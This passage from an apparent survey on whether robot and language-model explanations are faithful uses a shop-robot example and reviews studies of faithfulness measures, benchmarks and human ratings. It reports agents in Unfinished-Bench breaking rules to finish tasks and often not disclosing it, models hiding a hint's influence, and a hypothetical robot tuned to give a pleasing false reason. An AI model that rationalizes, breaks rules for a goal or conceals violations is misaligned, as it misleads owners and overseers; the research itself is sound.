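Nashed and colleagues decide in advance which variables they might want to cite as causes. Those variables can vary, and the rest form a fixed context. The context includes the discount factor, which sets how much the planner values later rewards, because they doubt that anyone would call it a direct cause of the behaviour they want to explain. They describe this division as a design choice.

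The division is reasonable for batteries but risky for planner C. A programmer who sees the one-item limit as a technical setting could put it in the context, and then no test would find the cause the owner most needs to know about. A safer list would include every limit on the search, even if the robot seldom mentions them in its everyday explanations.

### Measures that disagree

Even without these problems, two reasonable tests can give opposite verdicts on the same explanation. Shanklin and colleagues compare several measures for models that give a score s to each decision. Two of them are

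removal: s(all factors) − s(all except the cited factors)

retention: s(all factors) − s(only the cited factors)

A good explanation has a large removal value because the decision depends on what it cites. It also has a small retention value because what it cites is enough to support the decision. Researchers call these measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency, though Dasgupta and colleagues define sufficiency differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also rank a pair in the opposite order to a third measure, which checks whether numerical importance scores predict how the output changes.

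In the shopping example, if A cites only the theft rule, its explanation passes the removal test, because A brings the watch home when the rule is removed. It fails the retention test, because A buys both items when the rule is in force and it has enough money. For the version of B with the one-item limit and a fixed budget, the same explanation fails the removal test, because removing the rule changes nothing. It passes the retention test, because the rule alone is enough to keep the watch in the shop.

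Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures from the literature and conclude that the measures test different claims. "Because of the theft rule" can mean either that the choice depended on the rule or that the rule was enough to produce it. They find that the measures differ in which cases they compare, what response they count as favourable and how they combine the results. In their view, these choices should depend on what the explanation is for.

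Experiments on language models suggest that faithfulness measures often disagree in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such measures to explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Across four models, the measures disagreed on an average of 48 percent of the explanations, from 36 percent for Mistral-7B to 54 percent for Llama-70B.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to score better on one measure of faithfulness and checked whether other scores improved too. Four of the measures involve altering the written reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with filler. Training on one of these improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons. But training on the measure that adds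 mistakes lowered scores on the rewording measure in 8 of 12 cases. A likely reason is that the rewording score is higher when the answer stays the same, while the other three are higher when it changes.

Training on a measure that alters the model's stored knowledge, not its text, improved the other measures more reliably, doing so in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues still don't treat any measure as the standard for the rest, because nobody has an independent record of how these models reason.

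A planner with written rules is easier to test because a programmer can apply several measures to it and trace any disagreement between them to a particular rule or limit. After a norm violation, the removal test is usually more useful because the owner wants to know what would make the robot act differently. If C's owner is about to install an update that allows two-item plans, the most informative test is to try that change on a copy of the planner first.

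## How can an explainer be scored when the right answer is known?

Changing a planner's rules tests one explanation at a time. To compare explainers, a tester needs many questions with reference answers, meaning answers independently known to be correct. Reference answers can come from agents that programmers built to act for a particular reason, from exact analysis of a mathematical model of the robot's world, or from running the planner to check a claim about it.

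### Agents with assigned reasons

Programmers who write an agent know why it moves as it does, so Zhang and colleagues could score explanations of their search and rescue agents. The reason is less certain when a simulation assigns a motive to a character, because the character's behaviour may not express it. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a check in which several raters read an account of each character's behaviour and chose between two possible motives. The assigned motive matched 96.9 percent of the majority verdicts.

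Planner C from the shop example would fail such a check, because neither its ranking of errands above theft nor its one-item limit is visible in its behaviour on ordinary trips. A test that kept only the reasons people can infer from behaviour would so leave out cases like C, where a plausible explanation is especially likely to be wrong.

### Exact answers from a model of the world

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, get their reference answers from a model checker, the kind of program that proved 82 taxi networks to behave identically. They describe a small world as a list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′. The model checker then computes three quantities:

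V(s) = the highest probability of reaching the goal from s that any way of acting can achieve

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over the next states s′

D(s) = the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s that any way of acting can achieve

Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right. It has an 80 percent chance of landing on a square where V is 0.9, a 10 percent chance of sliding to one where V is 0.5, and a 10 percent chance of falling into a trap, where V is 0. The value of moving right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77. If every other action has a lower value, the statement "right is the best action" can be scored as correct without anyone judging how convincing it sounds.

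Gross and Spieker put ten types of question to language models.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| One state | How likely is success from here? Is this a bottleneck, which every successful run must pass through? |
| The actions in one state | Which is best? Which is worst? How do they all rank? |
| A group of states | Does it contain a bottleneck? Does it contain a dead end, where success is no longer possible? |
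| Two states | Which is more promising? Which is safer? Which is the bottleneck? |

The program tests whether a state is a bottleneck by trapping the robot there and checking whether its chance of success from the start falls to zero.

The program also selects the cases it expects to be hardest. For the best-action question, it uses

difficulty = 1 − (number of best actions / number of available actions)

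so a state with one best action out of four scores 0.75. When a question compares two states, difficulty rises as their values get closer. For bottlenecks, the program favours states that lie on many routes, because these look like bottlenecks even when a way round exists.

### What three language models got right

Gross and Spieker used seven environments, including a delivery task, a dam-control task and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. They used up to 20 states per category and asked each question once. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

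| Source of answers | Hard cases | Randomly chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The test clearly separates the models, but choosing hard cases had only a modest effect. Across 220 comparisons, scores were lower on the hard cases in 75, higher in 61 and equal in 84 (p = 0.035). Part of this effect has nothing to do with understanding. On the best-action question, the score for random answers fell in all seven environments, from an average of 0.64 to 0.33, because the program had picked states where few actions are right. This drop is systematic, though Gross and Spieker treat changes in the score for random answers as noise.

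The hardest questions were whether a group contains a dead end (0.59), which action is worst (0.60) and whether a group contains a bottleneck (0.63). Guessing would score about 0.5 on the two group questions, because they have yes-or-no answers and the program balances the cases.

Some of the scores are based on very little data. In four environments, every score for picking the safer or more promising of two states is exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers. This suggests that each of these scores comes from a single case, yet it counts as much towards the average as a score based on 20 cases.

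### Knowing the world is not knowing the planner

The language models in this test receive a description of the world and a state, but no planner. They answer questions about the best possible behaviour, so their scores measure knowledge of the environment. Gross and Spieker call this knowledge a necessary condition for faithful explanation, since a model that can't tell which actions are good has no basis for explaining why anyone chose one of them.

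The condition applies to explainers that rely on their own understanding. A template that copies the deciding rule from a planner's trace can be faithful without any information about the world. Even a language model with a perfect score can still rationalize. It could correctly identify buying the glasses and stealing the watch as C's best plan by C's own ranking, but ignore this and cite the theft rule.

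Gross and Spieker also suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same language models where no formal model exists. They have not tested this, and they caution that results from seven small environments may not carry over to larger tasks.

### Checking claims about one fixed planner

The same method could check claims about a particular robot. Gross and Spieker note that such questions fit their scheme, though they test none. Fixing the robot's policy π turns the model into a Markov chain, in which only chance determines what happens next. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes a tool that builds such a chain for a single medical treatment policy and answers questions about it, without first building the full model.

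In the shop example, a programmer would label each state "theft" if the robot has left with an unpaid item, and "errand broken" if it has left something behind. The model checker could then test the claims in the next table, which assumes the robot has money for one item unless stated otherwise. Planner A compares all plans, and planner B deletes those involving theft before comparing the rest.

| Claim | Computation | A | B | C |
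|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I had to break one of my rules." | Lowest probability, over all policies, of theft or a broken errand | 1, so true | 1, so true | 1, so true |
| "I wouldn't steal even with no money." | Probability of theft under this robot's policy, starting with an empty wallet | 0, so true | 0, so true | 1, so false |
| "I left the watch because theft is the more important rule." | Probability of theft before and after swapping the rules' ranks and planning again | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 0 | Stays at 0 |

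The first two claims concern what is possible and what the robot does, so one run of the model checker is enough to check each. The third concerns a cause, so the tester has to compare two policies, one computed under each ranking. A benchmark of norm explanations would need this kind of comparison, because even exact knowledge of a policy's behaviour doesn't show what caused it.

### Running the planner on the claim

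Many planners are too large for a model checker, but a tester can still run them on chosen inputs. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, build an explainer on this principle. It is "agentic" because a language model chooses which analysis tools to run and puts their results into words. Kim and colleagues count a claim as directly verifiable if some run of the model being explained determines whether it is true. For example, "in the edited state s′, the model chooses action a" is true exactly when

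a = π(s′)

Two of their tools produce such evidence. One edits the state and reports the model's new choice. The other searches for edits that change the choice, and accepts an edit only after running the model on it. Two more tools estimate how much each input contributed and pick out important moments in a run. The explainer can use these last two to propose claims but not to confirm them.

The language model first drafts an explanation, and the method, called FAX, then checks the draft:

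1. It splits the draft into separate claims and notes the evidence for each.
2. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests whose results could contradict the claim.
3. It runs the model and marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
4. It rewrites the explanation, keeping corroborated claims, removing or correcting refuted ones, and omitting or hedging the rest.

Suppose the draft says that a game-playing program made a stone pickaxe in order to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails.

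The benchmark uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Kim and colleagues trained three programs with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one loses reward for attacking monsters. The 41 test questions include why a program collects wood and when it will sleep. A language model writes five predictions from each answer. Each prediction consists of an edit to the scene and the action that the explanation implies the program will then take. The benchmark runs the program on each edited scene, and the score is the share of predictions that come true.

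| Explainer | Correct predictions | Relevance to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output from the tools | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general instruction to reflect on the draft | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.98 |

The language model's answers were almost perfectly relevant whether or not their predictions came true, so a reader judging by relevance would not have noticed which predictions failed. Rewriting alone doesn't explain FAX's gain. When Kim and colleagues started from identical drafts and scored the results together, FAX scored 0.22 higher than general reflection and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. They did not test an explainer that makes as many extra runs without aiming them at particular claims. The checking also increased the text processed per question from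 about 15,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 39,000.

The scoring may favour FAX, because FAX tests its claims by editing scenes and the benchmark scores them the same way. An explanation that reports the result of an edit gives the evaluator a prediction that is easy to copy. In separate tests on tables of data, Kim and colleagues give copied edits less weight, but they describe no such adjustment for Crafter.

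Those separate tests show how general knowledge can be mistaken for faithfulness. On familiar datasets about diabetes, reoffending and credit, a language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70 (chance is 0.5). The model without tools could guess that a diabetes classifier relies on blood glucose. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important input from each classifier and retrained it, the score without tools fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX scored 0.71. Similarly, an explainer that always cites the theft rule could score well on a benchmark of ordinary robots.

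### Claims that pass but leave out the reason

Suppose planner A's robot says, "With enough money for both items, I would have brought both home." Running the planner with a bigger budget confirms this claim, which gives the owner some information about the robot but omits the theft rule. Without that rule, the robot would have brought both items home even with the original budget. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a successful edit does not prove a unique cause. Their score measures whether an explanation's predictions hold, not how much of the decision it covers, so they report a separate rating for how informative it is.

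Norms are also hard to check, because the Crafter tool edits the state but not the rules, and a norm that applies on every trip is not part of the state. If A's draft explanation mentioned both the budget and the higher rank of the theft rule, a checker like this could corroborate the budget but might have no test for the ranking. It would then mark the ranking as inconclusive and omit or hedge it, so the checked explanation would contain less of the real reason than the draft. To test the ranking, the checker would need a tool that edits norms and reruns the planner.

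A system with written rules can guarantee that the conditions it cites affect its decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials, and proves that reversing the conditions the system cites as pivotal reverses its decision. If a trial accepts only stage IV cancer and the system cites this to exclude a patient, changing the patient's stage to IV must make them eligible. A patient who also fails a kidney test would still be ineligible, so the explanation would have to cite both conditions. A's remark about money would also meet this standard, since a bigger budget changes the choice.

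### Steps that lead to the right answer

Another approach treats an explanation as a set of instructions and checks whether following them gives the right result. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) applies this to language models answering test questions. The model writes its steps without intermediate numbers or the final answer. A separate language model, with tools such as a calculator, receives only the steps and tries to recover the answer.

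When GPT-4o-mini wrote the steps, the recovery rate for questions it had originally answered correctly averaged 98.1 percent in school arithmetic, but 38.5 percent in questions that require facts from several documents. The recovery rate also depended on how the model was told to reason. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, planning before solving was about as accurate as ordinary step-by-step reasoning (70.0 against 71.5 percent), but 54.3 percent of its correct answers could not be recovered from the steps, compared with 4.2 percent for ordinary reasoning.

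Yang presents recovery as an audit of faithfulness, but it shows only that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer. The model may have reached it another way. In the shop example, the steps could be to list all plans, keep those with the fewest thefts, choose from these the ones that leave the least behind, and take the first on the list. Anyone who follows these steps on a trip with money for one item will buy the glasses, as A, B and C all did, so the explanation passes for all three even though it describes only A's computation.

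A faithful explanation can also fail the test because it is incomplete. "I left the watch because taking it would have been theft" is a faithful answer from A, but nobody could reconstruct A's whole plan from it. The low recovery rate for questions about documents may likewise reflect missing facts more than false reasons. The test is better at finding incomplete explanations than rationalizations.

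### Benchmarks for norm violations

No published benchmark appears to score explanations of norm violations for faithfulness. Several recent ones contain parts that such a benchmark would need.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 variations on the trolley problem with strictly ranked norms. It scores behaviour, giving each norm enough weight to outweigh all lower-ranked norms combined, except for differences too small to count. In the standard trolley case, a program trained only to reach its destination scored 0.037 out of 1, and one whose training also penalized norm violations scored 0.935. Researchers could also use the first program to test explainers. Its training contained no norm against harming people, so any explanation that attributes such a norm to it is wrong.

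*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by, so that an agent can't rely on familiar customs. A newcomer watches a simulated community punish violations and writes down what it thinks the norm is. The best language model completed its task without violations in 55.3 percent of test runs. The hidden norm is a reference answer for what the rule is, but not for why an agent broke it.

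A planner can also violate a norm because it never considered it. In *NormAct* (2026), simulated household planners went through 1,650 trials with no hint about an unstated norm. In 779 of those trials, they reached their goal but broke the norm. The most common diagnosis was failure to recognize the norm. If such a planner explained that it had put the owner's request first, it would be describing a comparison it never made. The published results cover whether planners comply, but not how they explain themselves.

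Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, come closest to collecting explanations. They gave software agents office tasks that the agents could finish only by breaking a rule, and ran each task with and without instructions to keep going until the work was done. The instructions raised the violation rate for rules in internal documents from 32.2 to 43.6 percent. A language model sorted the agents' stated reasons in a sample of tasks where the violation occurred only with the instructions. In 83 percent of these violations, the agent cited the user's goal. But the goal was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Their paired runs offer a way to start, but they ran each version only once, so some of the differences could be chance. The agents' final reports often did not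 disclose the violation.

Computing a reference reason also requires more care than computing a reference choice. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) rank 19 driving rules and use them to determine which of two routes is better and which rule decides it. When they changed how the program classifies nearby vehicles as ahead, left or right, the preferred route changed in 23 comparisons, but the deciding rule changed in 251. So in at least 228 comparisons, the correct explanation changed while the choice stayed the same. A benchmark has to take its definitions from the planner under test, or it will mark faithful explanations as wrong.

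## Can people tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one?

Few robot explanations have a reference answer, so researchers usually ask people to rate them. Raters say whether an explanation was clear, complete or satisfying, and whether they trust the robot. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that such perceptions cannot establish faithfulness, because a convincing explanation may not give the model's actual reasons. For example, the 89 people who rated the shopping robot's dialogues saw nothing of its planner.

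Wachowiak and colleagues point out that when a robot makes a correct decision for the wrong reasons, its explanation should lower the user's trust. A faithful explanation from planner C, which ranks the errand above the rule against theft, would alarm the robot's owner and probably get a worse rating than the false one.

Ratings are useful for choosing between explanations a developer already knows to be faithful. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people compared three styles of explanation and rated a more detailed one as more complete than another (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also rated the robot as more dependable with that style, but this difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.134).

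People's ratings of an explanation also depend on who gives it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) found in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* that a justification about eating cookies with friends seemed implausible from a robot but not from a human, and that it lowered trust in the robot.

### Visible errors and empty reasons

People notice some false explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each participant saw the same drives with three kinds of explanation and rated them from 0 to 10.

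| Explanation | Example | Satisfaction with explanation | Confidence in the car's driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.20 | 2.84 |

The errors in the explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving, even though the car drove identically each time. But participants could see that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian, so they were checking the explanation against the scene, not against the car's computation. If the car had braked for a speed limit just as a pedestrian stepped out, an explanation that it braked for the pedestrian would have looked correct even though it was false.

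Seeing several versions may also have helped, though a robot's owner normally hears only one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a language model's responses regardless of the type of explanation, but false explanations lowered their trust when they ranked responses side by side.

An explanation with no content might still persuade people. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot guided people through a simulated office, making obvious mistakes on the way. In the emergency that followed, a crowd ran towards one exit and the robot pointed to another. About 60 people heard each of the robot's messages.

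| Robot's message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| Invitation to follow, with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The empty reason did not differ significantly from either silence or the bare invitation, so this is weak evidence that empty reasons work. The last message clearly worked, but it was misleading because both exits were equally far away. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested a program that recommends food and found that empty explanations may produce as much trust as real ones. The study had only 30 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

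### Predicting the agent's next move

A prediction test is harder to pass with an explanation that merely sounds good. A person hears the explanation and predicts what the robot will do in a new situation, then the researcher checks the prediction against what the robot does.

Zhang and colleagues gave such a test to 29 people, using their simulated search of a damaged building. Participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. A language model wrote some of the explanations from the decision path through a surrogate tree and others from a raw history of the agent's moves. A template turned decision paths into words for a third set, and a human expert wrote the rest.

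The language model's explanations based on decision paths led to significantly better predictions than its explanations based on raw history, template explanations, or no explanation. The odds ratios were 4.0, 14.2 and 18.1, but the paper's main text and appendix assign them to different comparisons. The expert's explanations did not differ significantly from those based on decision paths (p = 0.455). That result rests on only 16 cases where only one of the two led to a correct prediction, so it doesn't show that they were equally good.

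Decision-path explanations helped participants predict much better than raw-history explanations did, but participants showed no significant preference for them in 81 direct comparisons (p = 0.28). In interviews, some said they had noticed that a raw-history explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy. They still liked this plausible explanation as much as the faithful one, or more, because it could have been right for an agent with a different strategy.

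Participants also marked statements they thought were false or illogical. Their marks had no significant relationship with the facts the language model had invented (odds ratio 1.62, where 1 means no relationship). The standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.3 to 10, so the study was too small to show whether people can spot invented facts. Invented facts did not significantly reduce the accuracy of participants' predictions either, so people can predict correctly from an explanation that is partly false.

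### Correct forecasts from a false reason

These tests measure what researchers call counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A listener would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, its explanation has misled the listener about the model, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

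They extended the test to longer texts by splitting each explanation into points and checking new cases to which all the points applied:

precision = points that appear in the model's new output / all points in the explanation

Human annotators gave GPT-4 Turbo's explanations a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical scores may be lower partly because of measurement error, since the program that split the explanations handled only 57 percent of the medical ones correctly. The high score for summaries is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because an explanation that a summary should include the key event will fit almost any competent summary, however the model produced it.

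The shop robots show how a false reason can sound plausible. All three say that taking the watch without paying would have broken a more important rule. That explanation is true for A, half true for B and false for C. The table shows whether an owner who believes it would predict each robot's behaviour correctly.

| New trip | Forecast | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for one item | Buys one, leaves the other | Right | Right | Right |
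| Money for both | Buys both | Right | Right | Wrong |
| No money | Takes nothing | Right | Right | Wrong |
| New top-priority rule to bring the watch, which costs too much | Takes the watch unpaid | Right | Wrong | Right |

C's false reply leads to correct forecasts on the first and last trips, and B's half-true reply leads to a wrong forecast only on the last. If every trip in the test had money for one item, all three replies would get full marks. A prediction test can therefore expose a false reason only if it includes situations in which the true reason would lead to different behaviour from the false one.

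Explanations can also raise confidence more than accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. When they saw its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Hong and Roth say that better prediction doesn't make an explanation faithful.

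*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic. It measures faithfulness by how much explanations improve predictions, and they improved predictions for every language model tested. The paper also presents evidence that the explanations contain information an outside observer could not supply. This counts against the idea that models simply invent their explanations. But an explanation can be informative without being fully faithful, as B's half-true reply is.

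People do worse when asked directly about causes. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the written reasoning of two language models on school arithmetic. For each of 50 sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would have led the model to write something different. They were right 29 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. When at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right 40 percent of the time.

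In one example, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than on the sentence that gave the distance. Some of these effects may come from disturbing the text, as Mendi and Bent found when they replaced reasoning with filler. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that readers can pick out the parts of a robot's written reasoning that mattered.

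### Requests that are both wrong and too difficult

A robot may have both a moral and a practical reason to refuse a request. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked people which they wanted to hear. Giving only the moral reason may imply that the robot could do what it was asked, while giving only the practical one may imply that it would if it could. Giving both takes longer and may make the wrongdoing seem less serious.

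In their videos, a small humanoid robot stands between two people. One is asleep, and the other tells the robot to do something to the sleeper with a cup. The cup's contents determined how wrong the request was, and the movement determined how difficult it was. Participants' ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, confirmed that both changes worked as intended.

| Level | Cup | Rated wrongness | Movement | Robot's stated chance of failure | Rated ability |
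|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Empty | 4.7 | Push it onto her | 10% | 4.2 |
| Moderate | Water | 5.4 | Drop it on her | 50% | 3.1 |
| Major | Hot coffee | 6.5 | Throw it at her | 100% | 2.0 |

Each of the 97 participants saw three of the nine combinations. After each request, they watched four refusals and chose the one they preferred.

| Preferred refusal | Push | Drop | Throw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
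| Moral reason only | 47 | 40 | 45 | 132 |
| Both reasons | 37 | 47 | 42 | 126 |
| Practical reason only | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| "I cannot do that" | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

People chose a refusal with the moral reason 89 percent of the time, and were almost evenly split on whether to add the practical one. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the movement affected these choices, and the statistical evidence against an effect was very strong. Hanson and colleagues had considered that people might always want the moral reason but want the practical one only for very difficult requests. The results supported only the first part of that idea.

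One participant who wanted only the moral reason said that the robot's ability to throw should not decide whether it throws liquid on people. Another, who wanted both reasons, noted that a user might later ask the robot to throw something away. The study may understate the value of the practical reason, because participants had already read that throwing was "nearly impossible" for the robot. Participants also considered every request wrong, so the results may not hold for minor breaches of etiquette.

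### When approval rewards the wrong reason

The refusals in these videos were scripted, so people's choices show which reasons they like to hear, regardless of what stopped the robot. Suppose a real robot checks its ability first and stops planning if that check fails. If someone tells it to throw the coffee and it can't, it refuses without consulting any norm. The only faithful reason it can give is then the practical one, which people preferred in 5 of 97 cases. If developers tuned the robot to people's choices, it would learn to say that throwing coffee would be wrong. Its owner might then give it a better arm, believing that it would never hurt anyone.

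This order of checks is hypothetical, but Hanson and colleagues cite an earlier robot architecture that considers reasons for refusal in a fixed order. They also cite work by Malle and Phillips on moral dilemmas, in which robots that justified themselves by appealing to norms kept more trust and received less blame than robots that gave correct causal explanations.

Tuning language models creates the same pressure. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that a human judge, or a program trained to imitate one, sees only the text and cannot check it against the model's decision process. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared pairs of responses that gave the same answer, but only one response in each pair mentioned the influence of a hint in the question. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the response without this disclosure in 63 to 71 percent of cases, depending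 on the model.

If the robot completed both checks, it could satisfy most listeners without misleading them by saying, "I can't throw accurately, and I would have refused anyway because the coffee would hurt her." The second half is a claim about what the planner would do with a better arm. A programmer can test it by removing the arm's limit in a copy of the planner. This test is necessary because either reason alone would have been enough for a refusal.

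### What a short answer has to keep

Short answers have practical advantages. In a second experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, a long explanation of why people should follow the robot persuaded no more people to follow it than a single sentence did (39 against 42 percent), and it added 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. But shortening can remove the true reason. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that picking the shorter response of each pair selected the one that hid the hint's influence 69 to 82 percent of the time.

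People's reactions don't settle how much an explanation should leave out. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), users put more trust in explanations that named the factor responsible for the robot's choice, and less in selective ones. Wachowiak and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer explanations with several causes, but they also describe scoring methods that penalize length, and conclude that how much to include depends on the context.

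Leaving out detail is different from substituting another reason. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) contrasts a robot that solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains the solution with a simple figure, and a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and says it did so because the old one was dirty. The explanation about the cup is a lie. The figure is harmless if the robot presents it as a way to understand the answer, but the explanation is unfaithful if the robot claims it used the figure to find the answer.

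A faithful short explanation of a norm violation has to keep the factor that decided the choice and say whether the robot could not do something or chose not to. It should also name the norm the robot broke. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) offers some support for including this unfavourable detail. Among the AI answers that people accepted, the share that were wrong was lowest when the explanation gave both the merits and the faults of the answer.

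A developer can test a short answer by giving it to one group and the full account to another, then asking both to predict the robot's behaviour in cases that matter to its owner. If the predictions differ, the short answer has left out something important. "I can only handle one item" is true of planner C, and people who heard it would correctly expect C to buy one item even with money for two. But they would not expect C to steal after an update that lets it handle both, so the short answer would fail this test.
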